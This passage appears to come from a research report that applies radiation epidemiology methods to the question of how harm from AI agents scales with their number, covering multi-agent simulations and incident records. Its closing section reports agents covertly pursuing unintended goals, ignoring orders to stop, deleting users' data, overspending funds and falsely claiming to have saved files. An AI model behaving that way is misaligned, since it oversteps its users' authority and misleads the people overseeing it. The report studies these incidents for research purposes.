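The best-known radiation data come from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that the main cohort has 120,321 members, including some who were not in either city during the bombings. About 80% have an estimated dose below 100 mGy, and only 2% have 1 Gy or more.

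*Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Grant, Brenner and colleagues, 2017) covers 105,444 survivors, who had 22,538 solid cancers between 1958 and 2009. The researchers attributed 992 of these cancers to radiation. Among women, excess risk rose in a straight line, by 0.64 per Gy. Among men it curved upward, from 0.010 at 0.1 Gy to 0.20 at 1 Gy, so it grew roughly as dose to the power 1.3 over that range. A straight line fitted to the men's data would give 0.027 at 0.1 Gy, nearly three times as much as the curve.

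The curvature has been hard to determine. Brenner, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of All Solid Cancer Mortality and Incidence Dose-Response*, applied similar models to cancer deaths and diagnoses in the same cohort. For diagnoses, the curve bent upward among men but not detectably among women. For deaths, the evidence of a bend was clear among women and borderline among men.

One likely reason is that "solid cancer" combines many diseases. Kamiya and colleagues report that a straight line fits most types adequately, but that a quadratic curve fits cancer of the oesophagus better, and a model with a threshold of 0.63 Gy fits a common skin cancer. The shape of the total curve therefore depends on the mix of cancers. Total harm from agents would also combine different types, so an analyst should fit fraud, deleted files and outages separately before adding them up.

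Even a cohort this large contains little information about the effects of low doses. The 27,511 people with doses between 0.005 and 0.1 Gy had 5,674 cancers. The fitted model attributes about 88 of them to radiation, but a count of that size would typically vary by about 75 through chance alone. The 2,060 people with at least 1 Gy had 752 cancers, of which the model attributes about 361 to radiation, and that count would typically vary by only 27 through chance.

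An excess, measured in standard errors, is roughly the excess relative risk times the square root of the number of background cases. At an excess relative risk of 0.5 per Gy, reaching two standard errors takes about 1,600 background cancers if everyone received 0.1 Gy, and 160,000 if everyone received 0.01 Gy. Telling two dose-response shapes apart is harder. Distinguishing an excess relative risk of 0.027 from one of 0.010 among men at 0.1 Gy would take about 14,000 cancers at that dose, but the cohort has 2,635 among men in the whole range from 0.005 to 0.1 Gy.

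The search for a threshold ran into the same difficulty. The best estimate for men was 0.75 Gy, but a model with no threshold fitted almost as well. For women the best estimate was 0.08 Gy, with a 95% interval that included zero and extended to 0.2 Gy.

Low doses provide so little information that analysts have reached opposite conclusions from data on the same A-bomb survivors. Dropkin (2007), in *Low dose radiation and cancer in A-bomb survivors*, analyzed only doses up to 20 mSv (about 20 mGy here) and found a risk several orders of magnitude above the usual extrapolation. *A message to Fukushima* argues that low doses did no detectable harm and may have been protective.

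### Nuclear workers

One response is to study more people with low doses. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows 309,932 workers from France, the United Kingdom and the United States whose badges recorded their radiation exposure. Those with any recorded exposure accumulated an average of 20.9 mGy. The latest update, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023), reports 28,089 deaths from solid cancer and estimates that the death rate from these cancers rises by 52% per Gy, or about 1% at the average dose.

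They also repeated the analysis using only lower doses.

| Range of cumulative dose | Excess relative rate per Gy | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The slope appears to be steeper at low doses, the opposite of the curve among male survivors, but the evidence for a bend is weak. Adding a squared term reduced the deviance by 2.51, too little to reject a straight line at the 5% level, though enough to give the curve a slightly better AIC. Below 20 mGy, the interval runs from a protective effect to a slope eight times the overall estimate. Even that wide interval makes Dropkin's much larger estimate look implausible, at least for adults who receive their dose gradually.

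Regulators have to act before researchers settle the matter. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping its requirement that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the requirement is based on the linear no-threshold model. If that model is right, every reduction in dose prevents some cancers, but if there is a threshold, reducing doses already below it prevents none.

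### Errors in the measured dose

Cases are too few, and the doses themselves are also uncertain. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* distinguishes two kinds of random error. Classical error comes from an imprecise instrument, whose readings scatter around the true dose. Berkson error arises when an analyst assigns everyone in a group the group's average dose, and their true doses scatter around that average.

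If the true relationship is a straight line, classical error flattens it, while Berkson error leaves the slope right on average. According to *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, both make an effect harder to detect. Classical error also makes a curve look straighter, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. In *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, the curve became flatter as the error increased, even with a simulated population of a million people.

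Errors in recorded hours can make a sudden jump in risk look like a gradual rise that starts well below the true threshold. Suppose 10% of users with more than 10 agent-hours a week suffer a loss, and nobody with fewer does. Suppose also that recorded hours are typically wrong by a factor of two, and that true hours are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then about 1.6% of users recorded at 5 hours will suffer a loss, because some of them really had more than 10. The share rises to 5% at 10 recorded hours and 8.4% at 20.

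Toxicologists disagree about how often this happens. Some argue that smoothing methods can find a threshold even when measurement error is extreme. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* disputes that claim and gives measurement error as one reason human studies can look linear when animal studies don't.

Dose errors that many people share can create a bend in the dose-response curve as well as hide one. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* simulated workers whose risk followed a known curve. When the dose errors included shared components, the estimated slope was six to eight times as steep at low exposures as at high ones. The wrong model scored best on a fit criterion similar to AIC in all of these simulations. Such criteria compare models using the recorded doses, so they can't detect errors in those doses.

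INWORKS may show some of these effects. The estimated slope was 0.20 per Gy among workers hired before 1958, when badges were cruder, and 1.22 per Gy among those hired later. But the bend persisted among workers hired from 1965 onwards, so Richardson and colleagues doubt that errors in the badge readings fully explain it. The bend almost disappeared when they left out workers flagged as possibly having radioactive material in their bodies, which suggests that something about those workers other than badge errors was partly responsible.

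Researchers reconstructed the survivors' doses afterwards from where each person was, their posture, and what stood between them and the bomb. They used nuclear tests in Nevada to measure how much radiation Japanese-style wooden houses block. Grant and colleagues assumed that the resulting doses were still typically wrong by 35% and corrected for it. The latest revision of the doses had the most influence of the possible sources they checked for the men's upward curve.

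Exposure to agents would be hard to measure to within 35%. The possible counts for Moltbook differed by a factor of more than 90, and one agent-hour can contain a single call to a model or thousands. A platform that assigns its average agent-hours to every user introduces Berkson error, while one that detects only agents that identify themselves undercounts many users' exposure at once. Investigators may also look for agents mainly after something goes wrong. That would raise the recorded dose of users who suffered a loss, and could produce a rising dose-response curve even if agents caused none of the losses.

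### Agent-hours as a dose

With adequate records, dose-response methods apply fairly directly to AI agents. The dose is agent-hours per user per month, and the response is the share of users who suffer a given harm. An analyst would group users by dose, adjust for differences between light and heavy users, and compare the four dose-response shapes.

A check used in INWORKS would help with the adjustment. Richardson and colleagues had no individual smoking records, and smoking could have distorted the results if workers with higher doses also smoked more. So they looked at deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause. These deaths showed little relation to dose. Someone studying agents could check a harm that agents can't cause, such as the theft of a physical bank card. If heavy users of agents also have more cards stolen,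 part of the apparent effect of agents probably comes from how those users live or spend.

The curve's shape would matter for only some kinds of growth. Suppose users don't affect one another. If a service doubles its users and each keeps the same number of agent-hours, total harm doubles whatever the shape, because the dose per user hasn't changed. If the same users double their agent-hours, the shape determines whether the excess harm doubles. An analyst who knew only that the number of agents had doubled couldn't predict the change in harm from the curve alone.

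### The smallest test of interaction

Testing whether two agents do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms requires comparing only four groups, whereas estimating a full dose-response curve requires many users at many doses.

Suppose an operator assigns users at random to have a purchasing agent, an email agent, both or neither. In the following month, 1% of users with neither agent suffer a loss, as do 2% of those with either agent alone and 5% of those with both. Epidemiologists would calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), using the formula in *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*:

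RERI = RR(both) − RR(first only) − RR(second only) + 1

RR is the risk relative to users with neither agent, so the RERI is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. Each agent alone adds one percentage point of risk, so simple addition would put the risk with both at 3%. The risk with both is 5%, and the extra two points come from the combination. An RERI of 0 would mean that the separate effects simply add, and a negative value would mean that the agents do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

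Whether an analysis finds an interaction can depend on the scale. If the risk with both agents had been 4%, an ordinary logistic regression would have found almost no interaction, because each agent doubles the risk and two doublings quadruple it. The RERI would still be 1. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* notes the argument that the additive scale is more useful for judging the public health importance of an intervention. It is also the natural scale for total harm, where the question is whether the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms.

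If the two agents are identical copies, the experiment compares users with zero, one and two agents. The two extra percentage points then estimate q, the harm per pair in the earlier equation for interacting agents. That estimate alone doesn't show how fast harm grows among thousands of agents, because the growth also depends on how many pairs interact.

With 1,000 users in each group, the test would detect the interaction in this example only about half the time, and with 2,000 about 80% of the time. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the method to more than two factors, but each additional agent doubles the number of combinations, so ten agents would need 1,024 groups. Testing only pairs would miss effects like the one in the naming game, where Llama groups reversed their members' preference only once they had six agents.

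### When one person's dose affects another

The radiation analyses assume that one person's dose doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This is reasonable for cancer, since a survivor's exposure doesn't give a neighbour a tumour. Statisticians call the assumption "no interference", and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out that it usually fails for infectious diseases. A vaccinated person is less likely to catch the disease and so less likely to pass it on, which also protects unvaccinated people.

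A simple epidemic model shows how much comparing individuals can miss. Suppose a vaccine gives complete protection, and each infected person would infect two others if nobody were immune.

| Share vaccinated | Infected among the unvaccinated | Infected among the vaccinated | Infected in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | – | 80% |
| 40% | 31% | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | Almost none | 0% | Almost none |

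When 40% of people are vaccinated, their risk of infection is 31 percentage points lower than that of unvaccinated people in the same population. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* calls this the direct effect. The indirect effect is the fall in risk among unvaccinated people, from 80% to 31%, or 49 points. Across the whole population, vaccination cuts the risk by 61 points, almost twice the direct effect. When 60% are vaccinated, the direct effect is close to zero because hardly anyone gets infected. Someone who studied only that population might conclude that the vaccine was useless, even though it had prevented the epidemic.

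A per-user curve for agents could go wrong in the same way. When crawlers overload a museum's website, visitors who have never used an agent wait as long as everybody else. Harm per visitor would then be unrelated to each visitor's own agent-hours, however steeply total harm rose with the number of crawlers. A per-user curve can also make security agents appear to prevent theft when they merely divert thieves to people without such agents and total theft stays the same.

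One solution is to compare whole groups. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives Hudgens and Halloran's definitions, which compare average outcomes when different shares of a group are vaccinated. For agents, the unit would become the platform, the dose would be agent-hours per user, and the response would be harm to all the platform's users, including those without agents. Researchers can also randomly vary the share of each group that receives agents.

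Comparing platforms instead of users greatly reduces the sample, because a study with 100,000 users may cover only 30 platforms. It also requires that what happens on one platform doesn't affect the others. The Moltbook leak exposed passwords to unrelated services, so an agent could have used them to do harm elsewhere.

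## What simulations show when the number of agents is varied

Real platforms are few and can affect one another. In a simulation, researchers can build as many separate societies as their budget allows and choose the number of agents in each. A sweep repeats one simulated experiment at many values of a setting, here the number of agents. It measures β directly, but only for the simulated society.

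### Designing a sweep

Changing the number of agents in a simulation also changes the number of harmful agents, their fraction of the population, or both. For example, if a simulated society has 100 agents, 5 of them harmful, a researcher can increase the population to 1,000 in two ways. Keeping 5 harmful agents lowers their fraction to 0.5% and tests whether the same number of attackers do more or less damage in a larger population. The researcher can instead keep the fraction at 5%, which raises the count to 50 and tests the effect of population growth when the mix stays the same. These two tests can give opposite results in the same simulation.

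Experimenters also have to decide whether each agent's number of contacts and the shared resources grow with the population or stay fixed. A thousand agents sharing a server built for a hundred will overload it even if they all behave well. Keeping the server the same size makes sense in a study of one growing website, but capacity should probably grow in a study of agents spreading across the whole internet. Running the sweep both ways shows how much the result depends on this choice.

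The numbers of agents simulated should span several orders of magnitude, with roughly equal ratios between successive values. With the same number of runs and the same scatter, a sweep from 100 to 10,000 agents estimates β about 6.6 times as precisely as one from 100 to 200.

Each size also needs many runs with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine chance events. If 6 of 12 runs end in a market collapse, the 95% interval for the chance of collapse is 21% to 79%. If 50 of 100 runs do, the interval is 40% to 60%. Using the same seeds in every version of an experiment makes comparisons fairer because each version then faces similar chance events.

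Adding agents to each run doesn't make up for having too few runs. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model private briefing notes and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same notes but didn't talk. Copies that wrote private reflections instead of talking showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining difference could be chance. The experiment is better evidence that agents drift during a long run than that they change one another. Agents in the same run still share a history, so Zheng and colleagues count each run as one observation. By that rule, 12 runs of 2,000 agents provide 12 observations of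 whether a society collapses.

### Market collapse in WolfSociety

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of agents and the fraction that are harmful in a simulated financial market. Agents message each other over a network, trade for 30 days, and see how their trades change prices. In the main scenario, harmful agents buy a thinly traded asset, promote it to others, and sell once the others have bought. A run counts as a collapse if the promotion spreads widely enough and the market also has either a severe price distortion or a severe shortage of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much).

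The simulations covered six population sizes, with 12 seeds at each harmful fraction. The estimated collapse boundary for each size is the harmful fraction at which half of the runs collapse.

| Agents in the society | Harmful fraction at the boundary | Harmful agents at the boundary | Increase in fraction that takes collapse from 10% to 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 2.4 points |
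| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 1.3 points |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 | not measured |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 | not measured |

Physicists call this kind of analysis finite-size scaling. They measure how a transition moves and sharpens as a system grows, and summarise the movement with a power law:

harmful fraction at the boundary ∝ N^(−ν)

harmful count at the boundary ∝ N^(1−ν)

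Societies of every size would collapse at the same fraction of harmful agents if ν were 0, and at the same number of harmful agents if ν were 1. Zhang and colleagues estimated ν at 0.22, so it takes more harmful agents to collapse a larger society, but they can make up a smaller share of its population.

Growth alone can therefore cause a collapse. Suppose that as a society grows, 3% of its agents remain harmful and no agent becomes more harmful. At 100 agents, 3 are harmful, which is below the boundary of 4.7, but at 2,000 agents, 60 are harmful, well above the boundary of 44. The society crosses the boundary at about 750 agents if the boundary follows a power law starting from 4.7% at N = 100, or at about 700 if it follows the line fitted to all six sizes. The measured boundary is 3.0% at 1,000 agents. If a collapse harms every agent by the same amount, expected harm grows faster than N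 over this range, because collapses become more likely and also affect more agents.

A second experiment kept the harmful count fixed at between 1 and 12 while the society grew. Zhang and colleagues scored the severity of each run by its worst day and fitted

log(severity) = a + b_N·log N + b_K·log K

where K is the number of harmful agents. Below the boundary, b_N was −0.89 and b_K was 1.68. Doubling the society with K fixed therefore cut severity by 46%, while doubling the harmful agents in a society of fixed size roughly tripled it. The decline with N was similar when total liquidity stayed fixed, grew with the square root of N, or grew in proportion to N.

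A fixed number of attackers may still do as much total damage in a larger society. The severity score reflects how widely the promotion spread, and a check of its components suggests that this spread determines when a society collapses. If severity is roughly proportional to the share of agents reached, the number reached is proportional to N times severity, or N^0.11. The same attackers would then reach slightly more agents in a larger society, but a much smaller share of the population.

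If harmful agents instead remain a constant fraction, K grows with N and the two coefficients add up to 0.79. The number of agents reached would then grow as N^1.79, close to the square law that comes from counting pairs. This could hold only well below the boundary, since a promotion can't reach more agents than there are. The exponent is also probably too high. When Zhang and colleagues used the severity formula to predict the boundary at each size from data on the other five sizes, the prediction for 2,000 agents was 1.1%, half the measured value. On average, the formula's predictions were worse than assuming that the boundary is the same at every size.

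### Network reach and conformity

In further runs with 300 and 1,000 agents, doubling the average number of links per agent lowered the boundary by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents follow social information more closely had almost no effect on the boundary. Their trades depended more on messages and less on their own information, but the promotion still reached about as many agents. Preventing harmful messages from spreading beyond their first recipients kept the chance of collapse below 50% at every fraction tested. Hiding the market's reaction from agents made little difference. In this simulation, the number of agents a message can reach through others matters more than how easily any one agent is persuaded.

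The average number of links per agent was eight at every size, so counting contacts would not have predicted the falling boundary. Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but one possible explanation is that the network is scale-free, meaning a few agents have far more links than the rest. The best-connected agents in such networks usually have more links when the network is larger, so a promotion that reaches one of them spreads further.

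### How firm the WolfSociety result is

Most of WolfSociety's agents are not AI agents in the usual sense. At most 10 of the 2,000 use a language model, and those consult it only every five simulated days, to adjust settings such as appetite for risk or how hard to promote the asset. Fixed rules control everything else. At the boundary, the share of harmful agents that use a language model falls from about two in five with 100 agents to about one in eleven with 2,000. This is a confound, because the mix of harmful agents changes along with the number of agents.

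A version with no language models removes that confound. Its ν was 0.16 over the five sizes up to 1,000, with a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.25. The usual mix gave 0.18 over the same sizes, and doubling the limit on language-model agents gave 0.19. All three intervals include zero, partly because these checks used six seeds instead of twelve. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the usual language model with five others, and the boundary fell between 100 and 1,000 agents every time. But at most 9 of the 1,000 agents used the new model, so this provides little evidence about whether societies made up only of those models would behave alike.

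They also ran a much simpler simulation, with no market or language model, in which agents join in once enough of their neighbours have. Its boundary fell even faster, from 1.5% with 100 agents to 0.2% with 2,000, a ν of 0.69. The boundary probably falls because of how things spread through networks in general. That makes real societies of agents more likely to behave similarly, but the result isn't evidence of anything peculiar to AI.

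The measurements at the two largest sizes are the weakest. Each boundary is at the highest harmful fraction tested for that size. Because the method interpolates between tested fractions, exactly 6 of the 12 runs must have collapsed there. With one fewer collapse at either size, that size would have had no measured boundary. When Zhang and colleagues resampled their seeds 10,000 times, only 37% of the samples had a boundary at all six sizes. In the six-seed checks, none of the three versions reached a 50% chance of collapse with 2,000 agents. Leaving out the 2,000-agent size lowers ν from 0.22 to 0.18.

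The estimate of ν is also sensitive to other details. Lowering the cutoffs for a collapse by a tenth raises ν to 0.27, and lowering them by a fifth reduces it to 0.16. In the main sweep, the boundary fell from 3.7% with 300 agents to 3.0% with 1,000, which implies a ν of 0.17 between those sizes. In the baseline runs for the test that hid the market's reaction, it fell from 4.3% to 2.75%, which implies 0.37. There is fairly good evidence that the boundary falls as agents are added, up to 1,000 agents, but the rate at which it falls is not well supported.

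It is also unclear whether the boundary is a true threshold, because the transition doesn't steadily sharpen between 100 and 500 agents, and its width wasn't measured at the two largest sizes.

Other kinds of manipulation gave different results. When harmful agents with many followers promoted an asset and sold into the demand, societies of both 300 and 1,000 agents began to collapse once between 0.3% and 1% of agents were harmful. When harmful agents placed fake orders and cancelled them, collapse began between 10% and 15%. When they traded with themselves to fake demand, no society collapsed at any fraction up to 12%, and the highest severity was 8% of the level that counts as a collapse. These experiments used only two sizes and didn't establish whether the fraction needed for collapse depends on the number of agents.

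### Cooperation in groups of 4 and 64

Harm can also rise with group size when no agent is trying to cause it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied games in which each agent can benefit itself at the group's expense. They asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies and then turn each one into code. For half of the strategies, the instructions were to be selfish, and for the other half, to serve the group. Running the code takes little compute, so groups could have up to 256 agents.

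In the public goods game, agents either keep a unit of money or pay it into a pool that is doubled and shared equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit only if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows slowly and disappears if they take too much.

To see which strategies would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. The users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. Welfare in the table is the share of the possible gain that groups achieved after 2,000 rounds of copying.

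| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing the group-minded instruction | Local exponent of lost welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% → 11% | 1.4 |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% → 9% | 1.3 |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% → 19% | 1.8 |

In the last column, H is the welfare a group loses and N is the size of the group. All three exponents are above 1, but they describe only a change in group size. The population was 512 at both group sizes, so losses grew although the number of agents did not. In the public goods game, the 512 agents lost 2.7 times as much in groups of 64 as in groups of 4.

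Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to luck in how the groups form. If half of the users are group-minded, 1 in 16 groups of four consists entirely of group-minded agents. Those groups do well, and other users copy them. A group of 64 would almost never be made up entirely of group-minded agents.

### Group size and the return on a contribution

The groups of 64 differ from the groups of 4 in more than size. If n is the size of the group, c is the number of contributors and k is the factor that multiplies the pool, each agent in the public goods game earns

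k·c/n, plus 1 if it keeps its own unit

Each unit contributed therefore returns k/n to its giver. Willis and colleagues kept k at 2, so the return was 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. For each unit it contributed, an agent lost 0.5 units in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one. Agents in larger groups had a stronger reason to be selfish, which could explain the loss of welfare even if group size had no effect of its own.

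The other two games have similar problems. In the collective-risk game, a contribution helps only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one contribution short. If each of the other members contributes with a probability of one half, this happens 38% of the time in a group of 4 and 10% of the time in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, an agent that holds back leaves more to regrow, but it shares the regrowth with 63 others in a group of 64, compared with 3 others in a group of 4.

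In experiments with people, Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the size of the group and the return on a contribution separately. Larger groups did worse when the return also fell, but the results did not support an effect of group size alone. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the experiments to groups of 100. According to a summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.3, but group size made no significant difference at a return of 0.75.

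A later experiment, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, compared groups of 4 and 40 at a return of 0.5, the same as in Willis and colleagues' smaller groups. The larger groups cooperated more in this game but less in another, where the benefit of full cooperation did not depend on group size. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* cites a meta-analysis across 18 countries that found no significant effect of group size, so human experiments give no general reason to expect larger groups to do worse.

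Holding the return constant changes what the group can gain. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* explains that an experimenter can hold either k or k/n constant as a group grows, but not both. A return of 0.5 in a group of 64 requires a k of 32, so full cooperation would earn each member 32 units instead of the 2 they would earn with a k of 2. Giving a group of 4 the return that a group of 64 has when k is 2, about 0.03, would not work either, because k would be 0.125 and contributions would shrink the pool. A fairer test of AI agents would hold the return at 0.5 in one sweep and k at 2 in another, then compare the results.

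For some real harms, adding agents itself lowers each agent's return from restraint. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down under heavy use. When one assistant makes fewer requests, all of them share the benefit, so its own share shrinks as their number grows. If the service doesn't expand, more agents mean weaker incentives for restraint. The cause still matters for policy, because if weak incentives are to blame, charging each agent for the load it creates could solve the problem without limiting the number of agents.

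Enlarging the population can also have the opposite effect to enlarging the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used another collective-risk game, with groups of six throughout. When the whole population was one group of six, copying the highest earner favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group. With a 90% chance of disaster if the group missed its target, 47% of the resulting groups reached it, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, whose members met in randomly drawn groups of six, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. That model contributed almost exactly its fair share, and groups made up entirely of it always reached the target. The favoured model switched from Qwen to Gemini at a population of seven or eight agents.

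In a single group, whoever contributes least earns more than everyone else, even if the group fails. In a larger population, members of failing groups also compete with members of successful ones. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) likewise found that cooperative strategies usually did well in a population of 12 that played in pairs, and noted the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues. Group size could explain part of the conflict, since neither of these studies used groups of more than six.

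### Conformity in groups of 20 to 500

The size check in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* is simpler than either sweep. The researchers represented larger groups by showing a single agent a longer list of other agents' opinions, then asked for its own. At every size, and for each of three pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed

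P = ½·{1 + tanh[λ·(m + h)]}

Here m is the first opinion's lead, which runs from −1 when no other agent holds it to 1 when all of them do. λ is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own bias. An unbiased agent with a λ of 2 would join a 70% majority about 83% of the time.

The bias tended to shrink as the list got longer, while λ showed no sign of weakening. A smaller bias makes it easier for a group to get stuck on an opinion its members would not otherwise favour. In the researchers' theory, this can happen only if λ is above 1 and the bias is below a limit, which is 0.27 when λ is 2 and 0.36 when λ is 2.5.

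The theory also makes a prediction about harmful agents that differs from the WolfSociety result. The ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents needed to tip a group depends only on λ and h. If those stayed constant, a group of 500 would need ten times as many stubborn agents as a group of 50, which corresponds to a ν of 0. The difference may come from the network, because every agent in this study sees everyone's opinion, so only the proportions matter, whereas in WolfSociety a message has to travel from agent to agent.

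The check measured individual responses to a list, and the researchers didn't run a society of 500 agents. Agents in large real populations may not see anything like a complete list either. A feed or a search tool would shape what they see, and the researchers point out that a small but prolific minority could look like a majority.

### Whether simulated results transfer to real deployments

All these simulations reached large sizes by limiting what the language model does. WolfSociety uses fixed rules for nearly every decision. Willis and colleagues consult the model before the game and then run code, so agents can't negotiate or rethink a strategy that fails. The conformity study gives agents no memory and two possible answers, and the naming-game sweep replaces the model with a table of recorded probabilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the choice of how much behaviour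 to leave to language models a central design question.

The simulations' shortcuts let researchers isolate the effect of the number of agents, but they also exclude some of the behaviour that makes large populations worrying. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a message board their developers had not planned for. Agents that can only buy, sell or send a message could not have done that, regardless of their number.

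A simulation with realistic agents may still produce an unrealistic society. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review of 35 language-model simulations of society, 22 of which relied mainly on whether the behaviour looked believable. The paper argues that researchers often treat plausible behaviour by individual agents as validation of the whole simulation. A simulation needs the right mechanism to predict what happens at an untested size, because two simulations with different mechanisms can look equally believable at 100 agents and then diverge at 10,000.

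The wording of instructions can also matter as much as the number of agents. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Presenting the same personality in descriptive prose instead of plainly reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents from 98% to 23%. This 75-point drop is larger than the 61-point loss of welfare between groups of 4 and 64 in the public goods game, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

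Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the new wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points, so interaction magnified the effect. It did the same for Claude and Gemini models but slightly reduced the effect for DeepSeek. If larger groups magnify the effect of wording further, researchers could mistake it for an effect of N. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run would use the same wording. Ye and colleagues recommend repeating simulations with alternative wordings and designs, and claiming only what holds across them. Willis and colleagues varied the wording to some extent, using four synonyms for each instruction. In the conformity study, five versions of the prompt all produced the same kind of curve, but some opinion pairs could trap a group under one version and not under another.

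Data from real platforms could show which simulations are most realistic. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) describes a study by Hashemi and Macy of 7 million posts and interactions among about 32,000 agents on a social platform for language models. They found that agents influenced one another, tended to associate with similar agents, and became polarised as a population. On Moltbook, by contrast, commenting on a post did not detectably change how an agent wrote. A simulation that assumes strong social influence might therefore suit the first platform but greatly exaggerate contagion on Moltbook.

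A better test would be to calibrate a simulation on a platform's records from when it had 1,000 active agents, predict the harm at 10,000 before the platform reaches that size, and compare the prediction with what happens. The simulation would need to include changes in the models and in the platform's rules, or it could fail for reasons unrelated to size. None of the sweeps described here has passed such a test. For now, the sweeps are more useful for deciding what to measure, such as how far a message travels and what an agent gains from restraint, than for estimating exponents for real deployments.

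## What incident records from real deployments show

Checking a simulation's forecast requires a record of the harm agents do in real use. Several organisations keep such records, and some of the counts are rising quickly. But the counts include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and they seldom come with the number of agents that could have caused them.

### Incidents posted on X

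The most detailed record is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. The researchers looked for AI systems that schemed, meaning they covertly pursued goals their users or developers didn't intend. They also included behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop. People often post screenshots of such incidents, so the researchers searched the social network X.

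The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 or more meant that misalignment or concealment seemed more likely than an ordinary mistake, and 895 posts reached it. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

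The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Most of the increase came late, with the daily average rising from 2.0 in the first 32 days to 3.6 over the middle 88 days and 10.0 over the last 32.

The scoring seems reasonably sound. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents got a 5, the minimum score needed to count, so the total depends heavily on where the researchers set that cutoff. The model also had instructions to give 0 to any post without a transcript. The count would therefore have risen if users had started to attach clearer screenshots, even if agents behaved the same.

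Merging duplicates was essential because a single case of an agent deleting someone's emails drew 112 posts, but it also introduced errors. The software initially combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which a manual review then separated. That review covered only groups of three or more posts. False merges become more likely as the number of incidents grows, because 319 incidents form about 24 times as many pairs as 65 do. The method may therefore slightly understate growth.

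Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Exceptions included an agent that gave about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to someone who had asked for a tiny amount, and another that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Each of these counts as one incident, the same as when an agent wrongly said it had saved a file.

### The missing denominator

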